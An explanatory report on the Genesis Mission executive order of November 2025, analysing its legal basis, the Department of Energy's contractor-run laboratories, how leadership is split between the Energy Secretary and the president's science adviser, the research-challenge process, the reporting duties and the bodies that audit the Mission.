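# The Genesis Mission executive order of 2025: authority, company partnerships and reporting in a US government AI project

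## The Energy Department, its laboratories and the legal force of an executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363, "Launching the Genesis Mission", on 24 November 2025. It creates the Genesis Mission (the Mission), a national effort to apply artificial intelligence (AI) to scientific research, and directs the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build its computing system, the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform). The Platform is to join federal supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories, so that researchers can train models on government data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. DOE is to draw on its 17 national laboratories, other agencies, universities and companies. The official text, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), has seven sections and fills five pages.

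### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to officials of the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but nobody seriously disputes that presidents can do so. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated.

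A president can therefore tell the Secretary of Energy how to use the powers that Congress has given DOE, but he cannot create new statutory powers for the department. Trump's order invokes "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no particular statute. The authority to carry it out comes from older laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024) lists several, including laws that give DOE general powers to acquire and maintain laboratories and to do paid research for others. When Secretary Chris Wright sets up the Platform or signs a research agreement with a company, he has to use powers he already held before Trump signed the order.

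The firmest limit on an executive order is money, because Congress holds the power to appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that an order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has enacted. The Genesis order accordingly makes six separate provisions "subject to available appropriations", including the one on demonstrating a first working version of the Platform, and section 7 applies the same condition to the whole order. The only cost the order assigns is that of its own publication, which DOE bears.

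Any later president can easily amend or revoke an executive order, and presidents have repeatedly reversed each other's orders on some subjects. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Congress can make an order's provisions last longer by enacting them as a statute, or it can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power. Signing an order also does not guarantee that its aim is achieved: Obama signed one in his first week in office to begin closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open when the Congressional Research Service described the case in 2024.

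Outsiders can do little to enforce the Genesis order. Section 7 rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so a university or company could not use the order to sue DOE for missing a deadline. Richards notes that courts can still strike down an agency's action under an order if the action conflicts with a statute. That protection does not cover a failure to act, so if DOE falls behind, the pressure has to come from the president, to whom the Secretary answers, or from Congress, through its hearings and its control of the budget.

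### The department and its contractors

DOE grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress put the project's laboratories and factories under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1977 it created DOE from that commission's successor and several other energy agencies. In his order, Trump compares the Mission to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition".

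The department also inherited from the war an unusual way of running laboratories. The government owns the site, pays for the work and sets the research objectives, while a contractor employs the staff and handles daily operations under what DOE calls a management and operating contract. The contractor may be a university, a non-profit institute or a company formed for the purpose. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the model was meant to recruit leading scientists quickly during the war, and Congress carried it over into peacetime in 1946. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories work this way, and the government itself operates the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

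Most of the people who do the Department of Energy's scientific work are employed by contractors, not the federal government. The department's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) counts about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees at laboratories, weapons plants and clean-up sites. For example, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee works for UT-Battelle, LLC, and a physicist at the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California works for Stanford University. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) explains that federal limits on pay and hiring mostly do not apply to contractor employees, which is much of the arrangement's appeal.

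The 16 contractor-run laboratories are legally classed as federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). This status gives them more access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, than an ordinary contractor would get. In exchange, they must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. These conditions matter for a programme that brings in AI companies as partners, because laboratory staff working with one company may hold confidential data from another.

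DOE keeps several kinds of control over its laboratories. Federal employees in a field office at each laboratory supervise its operations. Contracts run for up to five years at a time, and DOE can decline to renew them, though it often renews them. Battelle Memorial Institute has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. In 2018, after health and safety failures at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, DOE gave that laboratory's contract to a new partnership, although one of the partners, the University of California, had also belonged to the previous management team.

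Gallo sets out both sides of an old dispute over whether this is too little supervision or too much. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has treated DOE's contract management as a high risk for waste and fraud since the early 1990s. But three think tanks of differing politics complained in 2013 that hundreds of site-office staff were second-guessing routine decisions by research managers. Both complaints may be right. Since 2009 the auditors' warning has covered only large contracts and projects in nuclear clean-up and nuclear weapons, where construction overruns recur, while the think tanks were writing about the everyday management of research. The Secretary does not directly employ most of the scientists he needs for the Mission, so his priorities reach them through contract terms, yearly research funding and the field offices.

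### Science on one side, weapons on the other

The Office of Science conducts most of DOE's basic research, oversees ten of the 17 laboratories and is the largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences. Congress gave it $8.24 billion for fiscal 2024, of which about $1 billion went to Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the programme that develops and maintains computing and networks for science. The office reports to the Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil, whom Wright named to lead the Mission inside DOE on the day of the order, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

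The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. It has been a semi-autonomous body within DOE since 2000. Its administrator works under the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, in a separate chain of command from the Under Secretary for Science.

By Gallo's figures, these three of DOE's 17 laboratories spent about $10.7 billion in federal research money in fiscal 2024, half of the $21.3 billion total for the 16 laboratories that contractors run. Their part in the Mission is explicit, since DOE's announcement listed AI for keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable among the Mission's aims. Section 3(b) of the order requires the Platform to meet classification rules. A system that serves both open science and weapons work will need barriers between its parts, even though the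 order describes a single "unified platform".

Three White House bodies also have roles in the Mission. The order gives "general leadership" to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST), who is the president's science adviser. Michael Kratsios held that post when the order was signed and also directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The APST works through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agency budgets and normally reviews draft executive orders before they reach the president. DOE's annual report on the Mission goes to the president through OMB and the APST.

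### The six components of the Platform

Section 3(a) of the order requires the Secretary to provide the following, "to the maximum extent practicable and consistent with law":

1. Computing power, from the laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud systems, on a scale sufficient to train large models, run simulations and put trained models to use.
2. AI modelling and analysis frameworks, including agents (AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows.
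3. Computational tools such as predictive models, simulations and software for optimising designs.
4. Foundation models for particular scientific fields. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that users can then adapt to many tasks.
5. Secure access to datasets, whether proprietary, federally curated or open, along with synthetic data that DOE's computers generate.
6. Experimental and production tools for research and manufacturing that AI directs or assists.

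Much of the first and fifth items already existed, scattered among laboratories with their own systems and access rules. The order adds a duty to integrate them. The sixth was less settled, and the order gives the Secretary 240 days to review what robotic laboratories and production facilities the government has.

*President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, the White House fact sheet issued with the order, calls the platform "closed-loop" because the result of each experiment is meant to guide the choice of the next. Suppose a laboratory needs an alloy that stays strong inside a fusion reactor. A foundation model trained on decades of materials data proposes several thousand compositions, and simulations on a supercomputer rule out most of them. An AI agent then picks the sample whose test would be most informative, and robotic equipment makes it, heats it and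 measures its strength. Adding the measurement to the dataset changes the model's predictions, and the agent picks the next sample. The order sets security requirements for such a system but does not specify which steps need a scientist's approval.

DOE has since put money and staff into robotics. In October 2026 it chose four projects, each led by a national laboratory, to develop robotics and automation for autonomous scientific operations (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation*, 2026).

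### How the task came to DOE

In its fact sheet, the White House explained that it chose DOE because the national laboratories already had the well-organised data and large amounts of computing power that AI for science needs. As a broader justification, it claimed, without giving figures, that scientific progress has stalled since the 1990s despite growing research budgets. Even if science were speeding up, DOE would be an obvious place to put the Platform because it already ran large supercomputers.

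DOE had also been working on AI well before the order. Its 2024 overview, written under the previous administration, lists AI research and development among the duties of the under secretary then responsible for science and innovation. The laboratories had also begun using commercial models. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, describes the company's work with them over the preceding twelve months. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had spent a session testing frontier models, the most capable general ones, on problems from their own fields and giving feedback on the answers. OpenAI had also installed its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three NNSA laboratories to share. These weapons laboratories were among the early users, although one might expect them to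 be the most cautious about outside software. OpenAI is an interested party, and its account does not measure how much these projects helped the research.

Two policy documents from 2025 then supplied the framework. In July Trump issued America's AI Action Plan, a list of nearly a hundred federal actions on AI, which recommended investing in AI-enabled science and building high-quality scientific datasets. The order cites the plan in its first section. National Science and Technology Memorandum 2, dated 23 September, set priority research domains, and the order ties the Mission's agenda to it. Section 4 required the Secretary to propose at least 20 scientific challenges spanning those domains, so DOE could choose the individual problems within broad subjects that the White House had set two months before the Mission began. *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis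 Mission* (Nuclear News, 2025) lists the fields that the order names: nuclear energy from both fission and fusion, critical materials, biotechnology, quantum information science, microelectronics (including semiconductors) and advanced manufacturing.

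## November 2025: who the order puts in charge

Section 2 of the order splits control of the Mission between the Secretary of Energy and the president's science adviser (APST). The Secretary is "responsible for implementing the Mission within DOE", the Department of Energy, including setting priorities and combining the DOE resources used for the Mission into a single secure platform. In the Federal Register text, the APST's "general leadership" covers coordinating the other participating agencies through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) and issuing guidance to keep the Mission in line with "national objectives".

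The order gives the Secretary most of the practical work. Section 3 requires him to establish and operate the Platform, and he is responsible for six of the seven tasks for which the order sets a first deadline. The APST is responsible for the other, a review of the proposed research challenges.

Section 5(a) sets out the APST's main duties, which consist largely of getting other agencies to cooperate. He is to convene "relevant and interested agencies", with support from the federal councils of chief data officers and chief AI officers. The agencies are to align their AI programmes with the Mission, look for useful data and plan how to bring it in. They are also to run joint funding rounds or prize competitions and coordinate their research money and experimental facilities. Sections 5(b) and 5(d) add fellowships and international collaboration. An agency that is not "interested" can apparently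 stay out, since DOE is the only department the order names as having to take part.

The Secretary may hand the daily running of the Mission to "a senior political appointee", meaning an official whom the administration chooses and who normally leaves with it, but the Secretary remains responsible. The Secretary's responsibility is "within DOE", while the appointee oversees the operations "of the Mission", which on paper is wider. Since a subordinate can hardly hold more authority than the person who appoints him, the sensible reading is that the appointee runs DOE's part and relies on the APST to bring in other agencies.

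### If the Secretary and the science adviser disagree

The order has no rule for settling a dispute between the mission's two heads. *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes DOE as having "a central leadership role" and the APST as providing "overall leadership".

If the APST issues guidance that biotechnology should get priority on the Platform's computers, and the Secretary wants to give the time to fusion, the order can reasonably be read to support either of them. The Secretary can cite his power to set priorities under section 2(b), and section 7(a)(i), which preserves any authority that the law already gives to the head of a department. The APST can answer that section 2(b) requires the Secretary to act "consistent with the provisions of this order", and that one of those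 provisions lets the APST issue guidance.

The Secretary would probably win a dispute over anything inside DOE, because he controls the machines, the laboratory contracts and the staff. He doesn't control other departments' data or grants, so he depends on the APST for those. If the two couldn't agree, the president would have to decide, since both answer to him. Section 7(a)(ii) also preserves the OMB director's role in budget and legislative proposals, so a Secretary who won a dispute over fusion would still need OMB's support to ask Congress for the money.

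Friction is most likely over data, because the order makes both men responsible for planning its use. Under Section 3(d)(ii), the Secretary must plan how the Mission will incorporate datasets from other agencies, universities and companies. Under Section 5(a)(iii), the APST and the participating agencies must develop "a process and resourcing plan" for integrating agency data. If the National Institutes of Health held a genetic dataset that DOE wanted, the Secretary's plan might list it, and the APST's plan would cover how to transfer it and who pays. The health department would still have to decide whether the law allowed it to share the dataset.

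The table shows how the order distributes the main decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | Who else has a part | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first challenges | The Secretary proposes at least 20; the APST coordinates an expanded list | Agencies that belong to the NSTC | 4(a), 4(b) |
| Updating the challenges each year | The Secretary | The APST and the NSTC, whom he must consult | 4(d) |
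| Admitting users | The Secretary sets the vetting procedures; the order names nobody to rule on individual applicants | The APST and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, on partnership arrangements in general | 5(c)(iv) |
| Setting security rules | The Secretary | Nobody for the Platform itself; the APST and the Special Advisor on partnership arrangements in general | 3(b), 5(c)(iii) |
| Adding agency data | The Secretary plans for incorporating datasets; the APST convenes agencies to plan the process and resources | Participating agencies, with support from the two councils | 3(d)(ii), 5(a)(iii) |
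| Approving partnerships | The Secretary sets up the mechanisms; the order names nobody to approve individual partners | The APST and the Special Advisor, with whom he must coordinate | 5(c) |

Section 3(d)(ii) refers to "approved private-sector partners" without specifying who approves them. Presumably the Secretary or someone under him does, because the Secretary writes the procedures. The terms on which companies joined came later in the Mission's history.

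The order's security provisions are stricter for outside collaborators than for federal agencies. Outside collaborators face "uniform and stringent" rules on data access, while section 5(a)(iii) provides only for methods by which contributing agencies "are encouraged" to adopt suitable safeguards. Federal agencies already have cybersecurity duties under other laws, which may explain the difference. Even so, the platform the Secretary runs depends partly on the security practices of departments he cannot command.

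### How a challenge gets onto the national list

Section 4 is the only part of the order that sets out a decision step by step. A national laboratory might, for example, propose using AI to find strong magnets that need no rare-earth elements. That proposal would fit under critical materials, one of the six fields the list must cover.

The magnet proposal first has to reach the Secretary of Energy. The order sets up no application process for this stage, so he can take ideas from laboratories, companies or his own staff. He has to judge that the problem is of national importance and that the Mission could address it. If he accepts the proposal, it goes on a detailed list of at least 20 challenges, which he had to send to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST) within 60 days of the order, by 23 January 2026.

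The APST then has 30 days to review the list and, with the agencies on the NSTC, to coordinate an expanded one. If the Secretary had used all of his 60 days, this stage would have run to 22 February. Other agencies can add their own challenges at this stage. The Department of Agriculture, for example, might propose breeding drought-tolerant crops. Section 4(b) gives the APST no express power to remove the Secretary's proposals, and an "expanded" list suggests additions only. An APST who wanted to reject the magnets would have to argue that the word "review" alone implies that power.

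Once the magnets are on the expanded list, agencies taking part in the Mission "shall use the Platform" for research that serves the listed challenges. This duty applies only so far as the law, the agency's own mission and its available funds allow, so an agency with no interest in magnets would not have to start studying them. Adding a challenge to the list does not provide any money for it.

Every year after that, the Secretary reviews and updates the list "in consultation with" the APST and the NSTC. His position is stronger than it was for the first list, because the APST had to coordinate that list's final form and he only has to consult on later versions. He could drop the magnets after a year if progress was poor. He could presumably also drop the drought-tolerant crops, a challenge another department had added, if he consulted first. The order does not define how much consultation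 is enough.

### What the limiting phrases do

Nearly every power in the order is qualified, most often by some version of "consistent with applicable law". Even the Secretary's power to set priorities applies only "as appropriate and authorized by law". Officials therefore cannot treat the order as permission to ignore a statute. If privacy law forbids an agency to release identifiable medical records, the agency cannot put them on the Platform even if the APST has asked for datasets. The Secretary also cannot take money that Congress provided for one purpose and spend it on another by calling the second a priority.

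The phrase "subject to available appropriations" addresses a different problem, tasks that are lawful but unfunded. Five of the six provisions that use it involve other agencies: expanding the list of challenges, using the Platform for them, integrating agency data, running joint competitions and setting up fellowships. Section 7(b) already applies this condition to the whole order, so repeating it probably adds little legally. But the repetition gives other departments an easy reason to decline when the APST asks them to contribute.

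An official who fails to complete a task can therefore cite the law, the budget or the words "as appropriate", and all three reasons may be valid. Such qualifications are standard in executive orders, but they may leave outsiders unable to tell whether the official could not do the task or chose not to.

Section 7(c), which bars suits under the order, protects the government and its officers, employees and agents, as well as "any other person", a phrase broad enough to include the contractor that runs a laboratory. It rules out both procedural and substantive rights, so a start-up that DOE turned away from the Platform could not use the order even to demand a fairer hearing. It would need a right from another law, such as a statute on how agencies make decisions, or from an agreement it had signed.

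### Powers that the order assigns to nobody

The Platform is to support "large-scale model training", supply foundation models for scientific fields and provide tools for automated experiments. Yet the order assigns no official to approve a training run before it starts, halt one that goes wrong or judge whether a finished model is safe to release. It does not contain the words "safe" or "safety", and it provides for no independent review. The main check is an annual report that the Secretary writes to the president about his own programme.

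The Secretary operates the Platform, so he could stop a training run by refusing the computer time or having the job shut down, and the president could tell him to. But the order does not require anyone to look for reasons to stop a run, and it sets no criteria for deciding whether to stop one.

Suppose a laboratory and a company train a biology model on protein and virus data, then want to publish it for anyone to download. Section 5(c) requires the Secretary to have policies on who owns such a model and how to license it, and to vet the outsiders who use the Mission's resources. But no clause requires anyone to test whether the model would help a user make a dangerous virus. The laboratory might run such a test anyway, but it could skip it without breaching the order.

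DOE already has rules for dangerous work, and the order keeps them in force. Section 3(b) applies classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards to the Platform. Section 5(c)(iii) adds privacy and export-control requirements for outside collaborators, and section 7(a)(i) preserves the department's existing legal authority. Classification rules would restrict a model trained on weapons data, and export controls could limit its transfer abroad. DOE can also supervise laboratories through their contracts and its field offices.

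The Department of Energy also has staff for this kind of supervision. Its *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025) lists offices for health, safety and security, for intelligence and counterintelligence, and for information systems, all reporting to the Secretary and his deputy. A defender of the order could fairly argue that a department entrusted with nuclear weapons does not need the White House to tell it to be careful.

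That reply is convincing for the weapons laboratories and much less so for open science. The controls the order mentions deal mainly with what information a system holds and who may access it. A model trained only on public data, with no secrets in it, can still give its users a new ability. Existing biosafety or laboratory rules may cover some of these cases, but only by chance, since the order does not direct anyone to check whether those rules are adequate for AI.

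The reply is even weaker on independence. DOE's internal inspectorate for safety and security, the Office of Enterprise Assessments, works for the Secretary, whose programme it would be reviewing. In the November 2025 briefing, that office moved under the Office of Management, which reports to the Secretary and his deputy.

### The officials in the posts

The main officials stayed in their posts for most of the first year. Chris Wright was still Secretary of Energy on 22 July 2026, when he announced the first research projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) still described Michael Kratsios as the science adviser in October.

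Wright immediately used his option to delegate, naming Darío Gil, who had led research at IBM before he joined the administration (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*). Gil kept his job as Under Secretary for Science. The Department of Energy's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025, revised September 2026) calls him "DOE's director for the Genesis Mission" as well as under secretary. He held both positions on 20 November 2026, when Zhang (2026) published an interview with him, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

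Combining the jobs helps because Gil, as under secretary, already supervises the Office of Science, with its supercomputers and laboratories. A separate director would have had to ask him for nearly everything. But Gil is also responsible for much of the research that competes with the Mission for money, so a physicist who thinks the Mission has taken her budget would be complaining to the person who runs it. In his interview with Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission.

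### A department rearranged in the same week

DOE had reorganised itself four days before the order, and its briefing scheduled the announcement for 20 November 2025. The reorganisation created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum and an Office of Fusion, both under Gil. The order mentions neither office. FedScoop reported in *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* that the AI office's remit was unclear and that DOE had not answered its questions.

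FedScoop suggested that the AI office might absorb work from the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which had covered AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and semiconductors. The briefing lists that older office under a new name, the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, also under Gil. DOE therefore did not simply rename it as the AI office, though some of its work may have moved there.

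The reorganisation also narrowed Gil's job. His post was previously Under Secretary for Science and Innovation and oversaw the renewable, fossil, nuclear and electricity offices, according to E&E News' *Wright overhauls DOE, reflecting shift in US energy priorities*. The new structure has separate under secretaries for energy, science and national security, the last of whom also heads the NNSA.

Section 4 of the order lists "nuclear fission and fusion energy" as a single domain, but according to the briefing, the Office of Nuclear Energy reports to the Under Secretary of Energy, while fusion is under Gil. As Mission director, Gil can ask the nuclear energy office and the NNSA to cooperate. If the head of either refuses, he must go to Wright or the Deputy Secretary, the only officials in the department with authority over all three chains of command.

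The same is true of some of the staff who handle agreements. DOE planned to move most of its contracting officers and grants specialists, office by office, to the Office of Management, where they would keep serving the offices that fund the work. The NNSA kept its own contracting and grants staff. A partnership that Gil wants may therefore be handled by people who do not report to him.

### The adviser's post that changed shape

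Section 5(c) requires the Secretary to coordinate partnership arrangements with a third White House figure, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The investor David Sacks held that post when Trump signed the order. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that allows at most 130 days of work a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*. He did not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but he had to stay out of matters that could affect them, which could have seriously restricted his role in shaping government partnerships with AI companies.

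Sacks left about four months after the order. An administration official confirmed his departure on 26 March 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Sacks said he had used up his 130 days (PYMNTS, *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*). He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory committee he co-chairs with Kratsios. The order gives that committee no role in the Mission.

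In September, Trump still intended to appoint an AI adviser but ruled out his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group would answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other three leaders came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none came from DOE. Stan noted that the Force had no budget and no authority from Congress.

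Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, judged that chairing the Force effectively made Clayton the AI czar. But public announcements don't show that anyone has taken over the title used in section 5(c). The vacancy probably does not stop Wright from making agreements, because the clause requires him to coordinate with the adviser but does not give the adviser a veto. The Force also coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, so Wright may end up consulting Clayton, whom the order does not mention, about partners.

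## November 2025: what must be reported, and to whom

Section 6 of the order requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the president on the Mission within a year, by 24 November 2026, and every year after that. The report goes "through" the president's science adviser (APST) and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The order sets no final year, so the duty lasts until a president changes or revokes the order.

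Sending the report "through" the APST and OMB's director presumably means that both read it first. The order does not say whether they can change it, but the Secretary has good reason to settle any objection from OMB, because it also reviews his budget. The APST has a stake in the report, which covers some of his own work. OMB's director is more likely to be sceptical, since a favourable report may come with a request for more money.

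### The six subjects

The Federal Register text lists six subjects for the report. The first is the Platform's operational status and capabilities. Useful evidence would include the computing hours it delivered, how often it was out of service, and which models and datasets researchers could use.

The second is progress in integrating the national laboratories and other federal research partners, including shared access to computers, data and facilities. A practical test would be whether a chemist at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois can log in once, find a dataset held at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and run a job on it there. That would be more informative than a count of network connections.

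The third item is user engagement, including student researchers and training. DOE could easily count accounts, but some people never return after opening one, so the president would learn more from figures on regular use at each institution.

The fourth subject, research efforts and outcomes, is the hardest to document. The order calls for "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". DOE can count papers and prototypes, but the totals would not show whether AI made the research more productive. To show that for a new alloy, DOE would have to compare how many experiments an AI-guided search and a conventional search needed.

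Outside advisers to DOE later proposed measures of this kind. For research on magnets, the SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee's *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs* (2026) defines success partly as a tenfold cut in experiments and 75% autonomy in routine experimental cycles. For biology, it recommends the kind of accountability that protein research got from CASP, a blind test in which teams predict protein structures before they can see the experimental answers.

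Fifth, the report must cover the scope and outcomes of public-private partnerships, including any commercial use of the results. That calls for a list of agreements, what each side contributed, and any licences or products that followed. Dollar totals are weaker evidence. By November 2026, industry partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). That figure measures what companies offered, not what scientists achieved with it.

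The last of the six subjects is any need for new legal authority or for help from other agencies. The order directly invites the Secretary to report a problem only under this subject. A useful entry would name the obstacle, such as a privacy law that stops the health department from sharing a genetic dataset.

The list of items that must be reported does not include cost. FedScoop reported in 2026 that DOE leaders had not said how much they expected to spend on the Mission in total.

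### Work that leads to no required report

The order also gives the Secretary a series of tasks for the first nine months. Only the list of challenges has a named recipient.

| Due | Task | Named recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Identify and submit at least 20 research challenges | The APST |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networking resources | None |
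| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Identify the first data and model assets; develop a plan for adding datasets | None |
| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | None |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform | None |

Some of these tasks do not require a document. The Secretary could "identify" computing resources in a meeting, and the order does not specify who should watch the demonstration. To judge whether he met the deadlines, outsiders must rely mostly on what DOE chooses to announce.

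The annual report should include some of this work. A successful demonstration belongs under the Platform's status, and the dataset plan under integration. The Secretary could leave out the review of robotic laboratories unless he counted it under one of those subjects.

### What section 6 leaves out

The Secretary does not have to send the report to Congress or publish it. On the order's first anniversary, the Department of Energy (DOE) did issue a public fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It covers some of the same subjects as the report, but DOE chose what to include, and much of its content is counts of activity, such as 297 research projects across 369 institutions.

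Section 6 also sets no numerical targets. DOE aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, according to its fact sheet, but the order does not require the Secretary to measure progress towards that goal. To measure it, he would first have to define scientific productivity and set a baseline.

The order also does not require anyone to report security or safety incidents. The Secretary could cover all six subjects without mentioning that an intruder had copied a dataset. A reasonable defence of this omission is that agencies already have many such duties. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found that 80 of 117 federal cybersecurity rules requiring written reports duplicated others.

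The defence works for stolen data but not for a biology model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. Such a model might expose no protected data and injure nobody at a laboratory, and so trigger no report.

Finally, section 6 does not provide for outside evaluation, so the official who runs the programme also assesses it. Agencies commonly report on their own work, and their managers know it best. But DOE has a reason to emphasise its successes, because this report goes to the people who decide whether the programme gets more money and authority. Any independent check has to come from bodies that existed before the order.

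### The auditors

GAO, which works for Congress, has the broadest remit. The U.S. Code's *General audit authority of the Comptroller General* requires GAO's head, the Comptroller General, to audit each agency's financial transactions. A 1977 provision, *Functions of Comptroller General*, extends GAO's monitoring and evaluation to "all functions and activities" of DOE. GAO could therefore examine both what the Platform cost and whether it works.

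If DOE withholds a record, GAO can send the Secretary a written request, and he has 20 days to respond under 31 USC 716, *Availability of information and inspection of records*. GAO can eventually sue for the record under the same statute. According to Justia's copy of the statute, GAO cannot sue over activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records specifically exempted by statute. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit over internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. Ordinary classification restricts what GAO can publish more than what it can read, because some of its staff hold security clearances.

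GAO cannot make DOE act on its findings, but DOE must list open recommendations from GAO and from its own Inspector General in its yearly budget request, as it does in *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*. Congress can also require a GAO review by law, as it did for DOE's clean-energy demonstration projects, which received roughly $27 billion. GAO later warned that DOE might lack the capacity to manage those projects. An executive order cannot require such a review because GAO does not answer to the president.

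DOE's Inspector General works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The office has a legal right to DOE's records and can subpoena documents from companies. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 27 audit and inspection reports issued between October 2025 and March 2026, none with the Genesis Mission in its title.

Three weeks after Trump signed the order, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) urged DOE to set up a comprehensive governance framework for AI. It also reported that some contractors were still assessing their cybersecurity against outdated requirements, and that some sites took direction from their local field office but not from DOE's chief information officer. On the Mission's shared Platform, a partner's staff might therefore face stricter checks at one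 laboratory than at another.

The Inspector General also depends on DOE to carry out its recommendations. By March 2026 the department had accepted but not yet carried out 233 of them, the oldest from 2007. The office had no permanent head, and Sarah Nelson, an assistant inspector general, was "performing the duties" of the post. She reported no interference from DOE in the preceding six months.

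The public does not always see the findings in full. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General withheld an audit of DOE's cybersecurity and information technology governance because it contained controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The published summary, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), reports that DOE had no complete inventory of its information systems.

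### Information requests, AI rules and the budget

Anyone can ask DOE for a document under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the department refuses. Section 7(c) of the order doesn't prevent this, because the right comes from a statute. DOE's regulations extend this right to laboratory records that a contractor holds but the government owns. A journalist could request the annual report, but the government might argue that advice to the president is privileged.

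The act also exempts classified information, as well as companies' trade secrets and confidential business information. Cooperative research agreements, which the order names as one way to work with companies, can protect some jointly produced results from disclosure for up to five years. A requester might therefore learn that a partnership exists but not how well its model performed.

A separate OMB memorandum, issued in April 2025, sets rules for agencies that use AI. Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. They must also test and monitor "high-impact" uses, whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements but must report the waiver to OMB. The rules do not cover national security systems. A model that only suggests alloys to test would probably not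 count as high-impact.

Congress's appropriations committees have the most leverage. Most of the Mission's money comes from DOE's regular annual appropriations, according to the think tank IFP, so the committees can refuse to fund work that DOE will not explain. They can also call officials to hearings and write reporting duties into spending bills. Members and staff with clearances can see classified work, and a company's trade secret claim does not by itself prevent a committee from demanding a document.

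The relevant committees learn much of what they know about the Mission from voluntary briefings. Gil, the Mission's director, told Wilkinson that he had given them details, demonstrations and technical assistance. These briefings are useful, but Gil chooses what to show.

### The scientific advisory committee

DOE's Office of Science used to have six advisory committees, which covered computing, basic energy sciences, biology and the environment, fusion, high-energy physics and nuclear science (Berhe, 2023). In 2025 DOE replaced them with a single Office of Science Advisory Committee (SCAC).

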